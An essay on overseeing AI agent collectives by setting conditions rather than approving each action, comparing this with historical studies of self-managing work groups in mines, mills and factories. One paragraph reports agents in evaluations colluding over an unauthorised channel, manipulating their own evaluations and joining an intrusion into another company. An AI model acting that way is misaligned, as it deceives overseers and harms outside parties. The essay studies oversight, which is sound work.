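# Overseeing groups of AI agents by setting their conditions instead of approving their outputs

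## Approving actions and setting conditions

An AI agent is a language model with a role, a set of tools and the ability to act over many steps. It can read files, run programs and send messages, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Several agents that affect one another's work form an agent collective, whether they share a goal or compete. The standard example comes from software engineering. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes people increasingly defining goals, constraints and quality requirements while agents take over at least part of the planning, coding and testing.

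Oversight is whatever people do to keep a collective working as they intend. The most direct method is output approval, in which a person or an automatic system checks each action or product before it takes effect. An overseer can also set conditions and let the agents choose their own actions within them. A condition is anything the overseer fixes before or around the work, such as goals, rules, members, division of work, tools, access, communication paths, and incentives. This second method is usually paired with aggregate monitoring, in which the overseer checks samples or group-level results afterward without approving individual actions.

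Suppose an online shop has a team of coding agents that maintains its payment software. Under output approval, an agent that wants to run a command or change a file must ask a human reviewer and wait for approval. When the shop sets conditions instead, the agents make changes without individual human review. The shop states a goal (fewer failed payments, no change to what customers pay) and picks which models write code and which test it. It gives them a copy of the software but no access to customer records, and scores the team on faults that show up later instead of on the number of changes it delivers.

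*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of research on steering organisations, sorts conditions by what the principal, the party for whom others act, changes: the staff, the structure, the constraints and norms, the participants' interests, or the information they hold when they decide. For the payment team, that means which models take part, which of them reviews which, what they may access or change, how the shop scores them, and what each one gets to see.

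Real projects mix the methods. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) documents a project in which agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. The human operator denied them access to production data and decided what entered production and what became lasting context for later work. She did not read every line, but she had to know what each review mechanism had examined and what conclusions its output could support.

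In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for work after the fact or at the level of policy. On these definitions, approving a command and locking the agents out of the customer database are both control, while reading last week's incident reports is oversight. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. A company that replaces approval with hard limits on access therefore still has control of a different kind, but one that replaces approval with a mission statement and a monthly report has given control up.

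### What approval costs and what it buys

Let the payment team have 50 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, and let a reviewer need two minutes per action. With an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, the number of reviewers is

50 × 200 × 2 ÷ 480 ≈ 41.7

The shop needs 42 reviewers who never take a break. If each person can review for at most six hours a day, it needs 56, which is more reviewers than agents. Growth does not help, because the number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to both the number of agents and their speed.

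If the shop told its reviewers to spend only ten seconds on each action, four people would be enough, but it is unclear how much they would catch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its users to approve commands and file changes by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most prompts concern harmless commands. But it also reports a study of 1,053 paid testers in which a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Even a reviewer who spends two minutes on each action would reach the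 fiftieth prompt in less than two hours.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code. People guarding their own systems would probably do better, though the study does not show how much better. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. That check is still output approval by the definition above, with software as the reviewer. The arithmetic therefore rules out human approval of everything but not machine approval, although the automatic check let through 11% of these plainly dangerous commands.

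The other way to save labour is to review less. If people look at 2% of the actions, 200 a day, one reviewer can just about keep up. The quality of oversight then depends on who or what picks the 2%, and the rule for picking is itself a condition. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already follows such a rule. He runs three or four sessions side by side without approving steps, and goes back to reviewing each action when the work touches other teams. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the old management term "span of control" for the still unsettled question of how many agents one person can oversee this way without exhaustion and with tolerable error.

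Even 56 careful reviewers would miss some failures. Suppose one agent loosens a test because the test is slow, and another later relies on that test to show that a refund cannot go out twice. Each edit looks reasonable on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists collusion and cascading failures among the risks of the agent population as a whole, and warns that mechanisms built for single agents may not scale to them.

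Approval can stop a harmful act before it takes effect. If an agent is about to delete the shop's payment records, a reviewer can prevent the loss, while a monitor who reads the logs the next morning can only discover it. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, and that a question which arrives after an irreversible act is "notification rather than control". Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of single permissions, so people seem to pay closer attention to a few important decisions, even though small errors are not visible at that level.

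A condition that removes the agents' permission to delete would also prevent the deletion, but then the agents could not erase records when the law requires it. Approval is worthwhile for actions like this, which are sometimes right and sometimes disastrous, because no rule written in advance can separate the two cases. Waiting for approval does not have to stop the whole team. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) outlines a system that holds the one action, lets all work that does not depend on it continue, and checks the dependent steps again once a person has decided.

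### What an overseer can observe

Managers faced a version of this problem long before it arose in software. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a puzzle at a parts distributor. The 22 employees in its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouse had about 1,400 employees, of whom about 150 were managers. The buyers could put each part out to competing bids and get most of the information they needed from the price. The warehouse foremen had no such price, so they had to watch people work.

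Ouchi reasoned that an organisation can measure only two things, what people do and what results. Watching behaviour helps only if the overseer knows which behaviour leads to the goal. Measuring results helps only if good results are recognisable in reasonable time. He crossed the two:

| | Overseer understands the process | Overseer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Control behaviour or results (the Apollo moon programme) | Control results (a fashion boutique) |
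| **Results are hard to measure** | Control behaviour (a tin-can factory) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

Output approval is the most detailed form of behaviour control, and it assumes that the reviewer can recognise a right action. The payment team has tasks in every cell of the table. Renaming a field throughout the code resembles work in the tin-can plant. Making the checkout faster resembles work in the boutique, because the reviewer may not follow the method but can measure the result with a timer. Moving all payment records to a new database resembles Apollo, where both kinds of control were possible and Ouchi expected the organisation to watch every step because a single failure would be too damaging. Keeping the code easy to change for the next ten years resembles work in the laboratory.

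Ouchi's only answer for the laboratory was an uncomfortable one, which he called clan control. The organisation selects people carefully, socialises them into its values and then largely trusts them. Clans need stable membership, and they evaluate their members slowly and subtly. Ouchi warned that without high commitment they can drift a long way before anyone corrects them. It is an open question whether a group of agents can have anything like shared values. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the reasons people convey through socialisation and conversation when they delegate to each other must be made explicit in advance for an agent, in a form that the principal can inspect later.

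As an illustration, Ouchi also wrote that a bureaucracy can write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and leave the remaining 10% to a superior. At 10,000 actions a day, that 10% is 1,000 decisions, which would take 33 hours to review, or a little over four full-time people. That is affordable, but somebody still has to recognise which actions the rules do not cover.

### Why regulation moves inside the group

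A second old idea concerns the number of responses an overseer has. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety in 1956. Put simply, a regulator that must give each disturbance its own response needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

In this made-up case from the payment team, there are four kinds of change and four possible responses. "Works" means the software does what the shop wants, and the three numbered faults are different ways it can go wrong.

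| What arrives | Approve | Reject | Repair | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound change | works | fault 1 | fault 2 | fault 3 |
| A harmful change | fault 1 | works | fault 3 | fault 2 |
| A good idea with a bug in it | fault 2 | fault 3 | works | fault 1 |
| A change that clashes with another agent's | fault 3 | fault 2 | fault 1 | works |

A reviewer who can only approve or reject gets "works" in the first two rows and some fault in the other two, whatever the reviewer chooses. A group that can also repair and reconcile gets "works" every time. In practice, a rejected change goes back to the agents, who repair it within the group, where they can see the code, the test results and the other agents' changes. The outside reviewer could repair and reconcile only by joining the work.

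The general statement, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it, is

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, which can be measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's responses, E the outcomes, and K the variety that buffering absorbs without any response. The table lists four disturbances, which is 2 bits of variety. The two responses, approve and reject, give 1 bit, and K is zero. At least 1 bit of variety therefore remains in the outcomes, so the shop gets at least two kinds of result when it wants one. With four responses, the remaining variety can fall to zero.

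K matters a good deal for conditions. If the agents have no route to customer records, their mistakes can't reach those records that way, and nobody has to plan a response. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that the popular strong form of the law, which requires the controller to have as much variety as the disturbances, fails in general because it omits K. For example, a bacterium survives with only two actions, moving more or moving less.

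The law concerns only how many responses a group has, so it doesn't prove that groups should govern themselves. A group with a thousand responses can use them all in pursuit of the wrong goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and counts only what it will do towards control. It also considers timing, since a correct response can come too late. The law applies to whoever sets the conditions as well. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it, explicitly as an application rather than a proof, to analyse an audit that happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. A shop that sets its conditions in January and never revisits them is in much the same position.

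### Three positions

Researchers and companies disagree about where the main effort should go. Alignment means agreement between what AI systems do and what people intend, and some think it depends on institutions and interactions as well as on models. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) holds that aligning individual models will not be enough once agents work in lasting populations, and that people should keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks so that agents can act without a human decision at every step. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the economic argument that an institution can leave an agent's preferences alone and change its incentives, as property law makes theft less worthwhile than trade. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Federico Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to be "incentive-compatible rather than disposition-dependent",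 an approach that members of the same group have also tried in a simulated market. Their scheme requires rules that name the forbidden behaviour correctly, detection that finds it, and sanctions larger than the gain, and each of these can fail. Séb Krier, an AI governance specialist writing for the Cosmos Institute, is more cautious, calling the alignment of models "necessary, but arguably insufficient" and conceding that people can design rules badly and that institutions decay.

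Törnberg's main example is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can do things that studying each agent separately would not reveal. It is weaker support for overseeing agents by setting conditions, because OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, and that condition failed.

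Others focus on the values of each model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values that the company tries to train into its model Claude, which is meant to keep the same core values and judgment with other AI systems as with humans in the same roles. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information, never as instructions. An advantage of this approach is that values can guide an agent in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But a company can train only its own models, and Krier expects some agents to come from careless or malicious developers. Törnberg adds that agents built on one model share its systematic errors, so agreement among fifty copies may be weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic does not rely on values alone and also uses its automatic check on commands.

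The third position is that human approval is indispensable. Manheim and Homewood cite Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and notes that this is hard when many agents interact at superhuman speed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Critics reply that a person in the loop can have no real effect. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to confirm what a machine has already computed, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's worry that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures that no one in that role could prevent.

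The arithmetic above rules out requiring people to approve every action, but not requiring them to approve the few that are irreversible or very costly. Even as Anthropic moves its users away from manual approval, it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a conditions-based scheme has to pass

Overseers who stop approving individual actions must first show that the agents behave acceptably on average. On ordinary days, the payment team should do what the shop wants at least as well as a team under approval at the same cost. Törnberg wants experimenters to measure capability and alignment separately, because a rule can make a group more productive while the group goes beyond its mandate.

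A good average can hide severe failures. If 99.99% of 10,000 daily actions are harmless, one a day is harmful, and the average is the same whether that action misspells a label or empties a database. Approval has a natural advantage in handling the worst cases, and a conditions-based scheme has to match it by making the worst actions impossible or reversible. Testers must also attack the scheme deliberately, because a rare failure may not occur in a month of normal work.

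Conditions that hold in the first week may also stop holding later, once agents find a new channel, learn which behavior scores well or settle into habits. Most experiments with agents are too short to show this, which is one reason to look at human work groups, starting with coal-mining teams, that researchers could follow for much longer.

Finally, someone must be able to notice a failure and correct it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* gives four conditions that must hold for a regulator to maintain a legal requirement: the requirement is measurable, some channel senses it, a decision rule uses the reading, and an intervention follows. A company that samples its agents' work every week but has never settled who may withdraw their access, or on what evidence, meets only the first two conditions.

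## How autonomous work groups were managed and how well they did

An autonomous work group, often called a self-managing team, is a team of workers that organises a whole task itself, within limits that management sets. Research on such groups began around 1949, when Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that he and Bamforth saw groups of men on a newly opened seam swapping jobs and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The area's general manager had devised the technical layout, but the men had proposed how to staff it. They had adapted a custom from before mechanisation, when a small group took responsibility for the whole job of getting coal.

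The regional coal board stopped the research. It also objected to any published mention of the new seam, because other miners might come to expect the same. Trist and Bamforth's well-known 1951 paper is therefore about the conventional way of working and its troubles. Detailed measurements of the alternative came later, from pits in Durham.

### Two ways to run a coal face

A longwall panel in these pits had two coal faces, each 80 yards long, with a main tunnel between them. Getting the coal out took a cycle of three shifts, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe in *Alternative Work Organizations*:

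1. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the coal for the explosives that broke it from the face.
2. Fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof as they went. Hewers dug out the coal at the head of the main tunnel with pneumatic picks.
3. Pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward, and stonemen extended the tunnels, so that cutting could start again.

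Under the conventional system, each of these jobs belonged to a separate group. The face that Trist and colleagues studied had 38 men in 14 groups, and each group had its own pay note, which set its members' earnings. Cuttermen were paid by the yard cut and fillers by the ton filled. Nobody was paid for keeping the whole cycle running smoothly, so groups made work for one another. Cuttermen left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers set their props without much thought for the pullers, who had to remove them. Pullers then left the props lying in the track of the cutting machine.

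The men put up with this because management paid for the extra work. They spent 32% of their time at the face on work outside the cycle. Unavoidable causes accounted for 7 percentage points of that, and work that one group had made for another accounted for the other 25. Trist and colleagues call this "made work" and think the men colluded in it largely without noticing.

The supervisors did all the coordination. The deputies, the first line of management, spent most of their time on breakdowns and on haggling over which tasks qualified for payment. In one quarter, the price list for this panel ran to 170 items. Above them, the overmen moved men and coal tubs from face to face to help whichever was furthest behind. The night shift, which should have done repairs, spent its time catching up. A group that finished early could not start the next job because that job belonged to somebody else,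 so the cycle could never get ahead of schedule.

In composite working, one team ran the whole cycle. The composite face had 41 men on a single pay note, which they shared equally. They each had several skills, rotated among tasks and shifts by their own system, and went on to whatever came next when they finished a job. Their pay combined a fixed minimum, which covered all the minor and extra tasks, with a piece rate that made up 42% of possible earnings, so a man who left a mess for the next shift now reduced his own pay.

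### What management kept and what it gave up

Under composite working, management still controlled the production plan, the machines, the layout of the panel and the depth of the cut. The plan called for the composite face and its neighbour to deliver half of the pit's output with a fifth of its face workers. The shaft timetable determined when coal could go up. Management also decided which jobs had to be filled, and it negotiated pay with the union. The negotiations took a year and might have collapsed without support from higher management.

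Management gave up control of the work within each cycle. The men decided who did which job on which shift, when to rotate and how to recover from a delay. They had also picked their own teammates. The price list shrank from 170 items to seven.

At first, some deputies felt that their jobs had vanished. Most of them found new work in what Trist and colleagues call the "boundary zone", making sure that the coal face got what it needed from the rest of the seam and that the seam could take the coal away. One of the three overmen was no longer needed, and the colliery manager remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

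Deputies kept direct control where one mistake could kill. They had a legal duty to patrol, test for gas and enforce the rules for supporting the roof, and composite working left them more time for this. This fits the earlier argument that approval is most worthwhile for acts that nobody can undo. Handing the gas tests to the face team along with the shift rota would have been much riskier.

### How the two faces compared

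| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 38 | 41 |
| Separate groups, each with its own pay note | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule | 0% | 22% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks before the face first lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
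| Output per man-shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The composite face produced about half as much again per man-shift, but that figure flatters it. Its coal was 26 inches thick on average against 21, though it also had more stone mixed in, and the haulage that carried its coal away worked better. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency and divided actual output by that:

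conventional: 3.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 78%

composite: 5.3 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 95%

By this measure, the composite face did about 22% better (95 ÷ 78 ≈ 1.22). The measure fully adjusts for the conventional face's poor haulage, which may be too generous to that face. The conventional system caused some of the haulage trouble itself, because managers kept pulling maintenance men away to rescue faces that had fallen behind. Without the adjustment, the conventional face reached 67% of its potential, and the composite face's advantage grows to about 42%. If the estimates of potential are right, the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

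The difference in regularity matters at least as much for an overseer. The conventional face usually needed reinforcements to finish its cycle and still lost a cut after 12 weeks. The composite team needed no reinforcements. When it fell behind, it sped up or did the most important tasks first and left the rest for later. If the cuttermen had gained a large lead, the fillers held it steady, because a face too far ahead would have disrupted the rest of the seam.

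This is still a comparison of only two faces, one composite and one conventional. Trist and colleagues chose them as the most extreme forms of organisation they had met, and expected the better conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. They thought their result established the direction of the effect "if not the magnitude". In 1981, Trist put the advantage at 25% and described the two faces as similar in every respect except the organisation of work, which is more than the original study supports. The men on the composite face had also chosen one another. A team whose members want to work together may well do better under any system, and the comparison cannot separate that advantage from the benefits of self-management.

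Coal mining also suits this kind of oversight unusually well, because tons and finished cycles are easy to count. In Ouchi's terms, the managers could control results without watching behaviour. They would have had a harder time overseeing a team whose failures took years to appear.

### From coal to weaving

The next test was at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, which A. K. Rice of the Tavistock Institute first visited in 1953. The company had introduced automatic looms in one of its weaving sheds. According to Trist, Rice did little more than mention, through an interpreter, that a group of workers might take responsibility for a group of looms. The workers came back the next day with their own scheme and asked management to let them try it.

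Management agreed, negotiated a progressive payment scheme with them and let the trial begin. Trist writes that the results exceeded expectations. The company, which employed 9,000 people, extended group working to its non-automatic sheds, though not all of those sheds kept it. Party activists later came to the city to agitate against the experiment and threatened the workers' families, but the workers stood by it.

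Rice's *Productivity and Social Organization* (1958) presents the project as action research, in which researchers help bring about the change they study. A drawback is that the people who judged the scheme had also suggested it. But the case adds to the evidence from coal, because it shows that group working evidently did not depend on the miners' tradition. The miners had an old tradition of small self-governing groups to revive, whereas weaving at the Calico Mills had followed a Lancashire pattern since the first looms arrived 75 years earlier.

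The workers in both places worked out the details themselves, which is rather different from managers imposing group working on people who did not ask for it.

### The design principles

Researchers drew a set of design rules from these cases. They came to call the approach sociotechnical design because it treats people and equipment as one system. Engineers had usually chosen the technology first and then fitted jobs around it. Evidence from the mines suggested that work with the same machines could be organised in different ways, some much more effective than others.

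The best-known rule is minimal critical specification, set out by Albert Cherns in 1976, which says that management should specify only what is essential and leave the rest to the group. On the composite face in the table above, each job on each shift needed a qualified man, but it didn't matter which one. The conventional system also specified which man did each job, so a group that finished early stood idle. The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because somebody has to know in advance what is essential, and a safety rule that seems unnecessary for years may turn out to be critical.

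A second rule is to control variances at their source. A variance is any deviation in the material or the process that somebody has to deal with. *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (Engelstad, 1969) shows how to look for variances, using the example of Hunsfos, a Norwegian pulp and paper mill. Timber varied with how it had grown and how the mill had stored it. If the chemical pulp department did not correct for this, the papermakers further down the line could only downgrade the paper. Engelstad's team and the mill's technologists drew up a matrix of how each property of the material depended on the others. The matrix showed where a variance arose and at which later stages people could notice it, report it or act on it.

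They used the same analysis to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups. The boiling and bleaching sections were in separate places and had different operators, but both removed lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, so the work in one affected the work in the other. A boiler took 16 hours from filling to emptying, so the work also ran across shifts. No single operator could follow the whole process. Engelstad's solution was to put closely connected variances inside one group, whose members could deal with them directly instead of going through a foreman.

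Multi-skilling gives the group the means to do this. Trist says an organisation can build in spare capacity through redundant parts, meaning spare people who each do one job, or redundant functions, meaning people who can each do several. If a cutterman is ill, the first kind of organisation needs a spare cutterman. On the composite panels, between half and two thirds of the men could cut, so the team moved one of them to the job. In the terms of Ashby's law, the group had more responses available. Multi-skilling takes training, and it has limits. When the roof was bad, the composite team stopped rotating freely and sent only its most experienced men to the crucial jobs.

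Managers should manage the group's boundary and leave its internal work to the members. Engelstad's general principle is that a manager's primary task is to control the unit's boundary conditions, which include supplies, information, targets, relations with other departments, and what may enter or leave. Trist gives the example of the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, which Seymour Melman studied in the 1950s. It had 12,000 workers and only 70 foremen, about one for every 171 workers. At its car plant, 15 "gangs" of 50 to 500 workers arranged their own work and earned a bonus for finished products, while the foremen controlled the boundaries of the work rather than the people. Over five years the company gained market share, and its unit costs were lower than its rivals' even though it paid much higher wages.

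*Socio-technical Design* distinguishes self-managing groups from semi-autonomous ones, which have the authority to make decisions but may lack the means, such as the necessary information. The deputies in Durham avoided this problem by spending their days making sure the face team had what it needed. Managers who stop directing the work inside a group still have to take up the work at its boundary.

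### What later studies found

By the 1990s, autonomous groups had become a management fashion. A survey of the 1,000 largest American companies found that 27% used them with at least some employees in 1987 and 69% in 1993. *Why Teams Don't Work* quotes a popular book of the period that claimed Xerox plants with work teams were 30% more productive than conventional plants, and that Procter & Gamble gained 30 to 40%. We can't tell from these figures how the companies chose which plants got teams. If they started with new plants or good managers, the teams may have had little to do with the gains.

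A fairer test compares teams that do the same work. *Developing Effective Self-Managing Work Teams in Service Organizations* (Cohen, Spreitzer and Ledford, 1996) describes such a test at Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company. A panel of managers and union presidents identified 84 self-managing teams, in jobs from repairing telephone lines to drawing maps of the company's equipment. For each team, the researchers looked for a traditionally managed one that did the same type of work, and ended up with 50 matched pairs. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that it had a comparison group but nobody had assigned teams to it at random.

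The self-managing teams did better overall, as Cohen and Ledford had reported in 1994. The result deserves some weight, since matching rules out differences in the kind of work as an explanation. But local managers had decided where to create the teams, often for accidental reasons such as a supervisor's long illness. The performance scores also came from supervisors and higher managers, who knew which teams were self-managing and had sometimes sponsored them.

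The second company in the same report, an insurer called Aid Association for Lutherans, switched a whole division to self-managing teams in 1987. Productivity rose by 40% over five years, and the share of field agents who rated the service favourably went from 55% to 73%. But the insurer also flattened its hierarchy and reorganised by region when it introduced the teams, and there was no comparison group, so the teams may not account for all of the improvement.

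*Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (Toby Wall and colleagues, 1986) reports the least favorable results of the careful studies. In a field experiment of about three years, British factory workers in autonomous groups found the work itself more satisfying, and that effect lasted. The experiment did not show any effect on motivation, commitment to the company or mental health, and the workers did not perform measurably better. The company still became more productive because it needed fewer supervisors.

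That result is less disappointing than it sounds. A group that does the same work equally well with fewer supervisors has passed the first test for a conditions-based scheme, which is to do at least as well as a closely supervised team at the same cost. But the result is a reason to be suspicious of promised gains of 30 or 40% when part of the gain may come from savings on supervisors' wages. *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign* (Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) still describes the record of semi-autonomous teams on employee effectiveness as mixed.

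Comparisons of this kind test whether autonomous groups do better than conventional ones. Someone who has already decided to use autonomous groups needs to know which of the manager's actions make a difference. Hackman (1976), in *The Design of Self-Managing Work Groups*, proposed three things to get right in advance: the group's task, its composition, and its norms about how to do the work. Wageman (2001), in *How Leaders Foster Self-Managing Team Effectiveness*, compared this general kind of design with hands-on coaching, in which the leader works with the team on how it manages itself.

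Team design and leaders' coaching both affected how well the teams managed themselves, how well members got on and how satisfied they were. Only design affected how well the teams performed their task. Well-designed teams also benefited more from good coaching and were harmed less by bad coaching than badly designed ones. A leader with limited time should therefore start with the design, since coaching is least useful where the design is poor and the need for help seems greatest. Wageman observed existing teams, so leaders who design well may differ from other leaders in ways that also help performance.

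Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The best predictor of a team's success was the "employee involvement context", their term for how much power, information, training and reward the organisation gave to people at the bottom. The design of the work and the characteristics of the team came next. Leadership was the weakest predictor, and on some measures more of it was associated with worse results. The poor results may have led to the extra leadership, because leaders tend to pay more attention to a struggling team.

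Autonomous groups still need managers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Lead a Self-Managing Team* found that the best outside leaders excelled at managing the boundary between the team and the rest of the organisation, rather than simply staying away. The Durham deputies had learned to manage that boundary too.

The broadest evidence is Rafik Beekun's meta-analysis of 17 studies, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989). Productivity rose more in fully autonomous groups than in groups with partial or no autonomy. It rose less where the company also changed its technology, and more outside the United States than within it. Beekun also checked whether the gains were a Hawthorne effect, a temporary improvement caused by people receiving attention. The relationship between a project's length and its gains was curved, and the shape of the curve did not fit a temporary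 effect.

Seventeen studies are few for so many comparisons, so each subgroup must be small. The most debated finding was that productivity also rose more when the change came with increased pay incentives.

### How much of it was pay?

John Kelly had made this case ten years before Beekun, in *Job redesign* (1979). He reviewed the published cases and some new ones, and concluded that for all but a minority of employees, the improvements had little to do with more interesting or more independent work. He attributed them to changes in pay and control, job cuts and better working methods. Enthusiasts had also played down the harm to workers, such as more intense labour and redundancies. Kelly conceded that his theory had methodological and conceptual shortcomings of its own, but thought it explained the cases better than the old ones did.

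The original cases contain plenty of evidence for Kelly's argument. In Ahmedabad, the agreement included a new payment scheme from the start. *The Ahmedabad experiment*, a historian's study of the city's mills, describes wage changes in the same period, including new bonuses for quality and quantity and pay that depended on efficiency norms. In Durham, the conventional groups spent a quarter of their time on made work that management paid for. The composite agreement stopped paying for it and tied 42% of possible earnings to output. These incentives alone were reason to expect an improvement, apart from any effect of group dynamics.

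One reply comes from a second comparison by Trist and colleagues, between the composite face from the first comparison (No. 2 Panel) and its neighbour in the same seam (No. 1 Panel). The two panels had identical machines, the same pay agreement, and self-selected teams of 41 men with the same qualifications. But the men on No. 1 tended to stick to one main job and one place, while those on No. 2 rotated. No. 2 extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal in every period. When the work became heavier towards the end, single-day absences doubled on No. 1 and hardly changed on No. 2. Since both panels had the same pay agreement, pay cannot explain these differences.

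The way each team handled delays plausibly explains the absences. Men on No. 1 refused to pass any backlog to the next shift, so each shift tried to clear whatever it had inherited on top of its own work. Men on No. 2 had worked all the shifts and knew what each could manage, so they spread a delay over two or three of them. The organisation of the work affected the strain on the men even where output changed little.

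But the same comparison also supports Kelly's argument. No. 1 Panel kept much of the old pattern of one man, one job, yet it came within 3 points of its neighbour and sustained about 5.3 tons per man-shift. So rotation can't have been the main reason for the large gap between the composite and conventional faces. Both successful panels had a shared pay note and the freedom to carry on with the next job, and the conventional face had neither. Neither comparison includes a face that had only one of these.

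Shared pay and the freedom to help with other tasks probably depended on each other. A shared pay note gives a man a reason to help with the next task, but it is of little use if that task belongs to another group. Freedom to help is equally useless if he loses money by helping. If so, Kelly was right that pay explained much of the groups' results, but wrong to treat it as a rival explanation to that freedom.

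Trist also describes groups of 20 to 25 multi-skilled miners in the East Midlands who carried out every operation within a single shift. They all earned the same flat day wage, with no output bonus, and productivity was "unusually and consistently high", so a piece rate is evidently not essential. But the mine had introduced a new method of continuous mining at the same time, so it is unclear from this case how much the groups themselves contributed.

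Kelly's objection changes the conclusion less than it changes the advice for someone who oversees a group by setting its conditions. Pay terms are conditions too, and management kept control of them in both Durham and Ahmedabad. If pay terms account for a large part of the gains, an overseer who copies the autonomy but neglects the incentives should expect much smaller gains than those in the early studies.

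The Durham panels also show how a slightly wrong incentive can reduce the quality of the output. The bonus was based on cubic yards of coal, and stone earned nothing. If a man handled 10 tons, of which 8 were coal, 80% of his effort earned money. As the seam grew thinner, he might have to handle 12 tons to get the same 8, so only two thirds of his effort earned money. Over the panels' 20 months, the teams sent up more and more stone mixed with the coal. Worse geology and shorter working time at the face explain some of the increase, and everyone had known from the start that carefully separating stone from coal would endanger the cycle. Both panels still went more than 15 months without losing a cycle, so a manager who looked only at completed cycles would not have seen the problem.

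## How work groups drifted from what management intended

Drift is a lasting shift in a group's behaviour away from what its overseer intended, without any single decision to depart from it. It can happen while the group's conditions stay fixed, as in Durham, where teams sent up more and more stone with their coal although nobody had changed the agreement they worked under. Drift can also happen when the conditions erode. Some weaving groups in Ahmedabad fell apart after the company stopped keeping up their training.

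How to correct drift depends on its cause. If newer members never learned the old rules, tightening them won't help. Retraining is no use either when a team knows what management wants but has its own reasons for doing something else.

### The rules that teams made at ISE

The best-known study of drift under fixed conditions is by James Barker, a communication researcher who did three years of fieldwork at ISE Communications, a pseudonym for an American maker of circuit boards for voice and data equipment. He published the main findings in a 1993 article, *Tightening the Iron Cage*, which draws on 275 hours of research and 37 long interviews. He later expanded the findings into a book, *The Discipline of Teamwork* (Barker, 1999).

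Until 1988, the company's roughly 90 production workers worked on an assembly line under supervisors, with three levels of management between them and the vice president. That year the company abolished the supervisors' jobs and reorganised production into self-managing teams that each built and tested complete boards. The teams divided up their own work and had a say in hiring and firing. In a vision statement meant to guide them, management asked every employee to be a self-manager who takes initiative and responsibility, but the statement did not explain what that meant when a shipment was late or a colleague had overslept.

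The teams worked that out for themselves, in three phases.

In the first phase, the teams turned the company's values into their own. When missing parts put an order at risk, team members talked it over and agreed to stay until the boards were finished. After enough of these conversations, they shared a fairly definite idea of a good team member as someone who gets orders out on time and does not leave the work to the others. At this stage, a member who could not stay late explained why, and the others worked around it.

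In the second phase, the values became norms. The growing company hired new people, many of them temporary workers who had missed the early conversations. Existing members told the newcomers how the team did things and expected them to follow an agreement that the original members had reached for their own reasons. Temporary workers had little room to object, since the team's opinion of them affected whether they got a permanent job.

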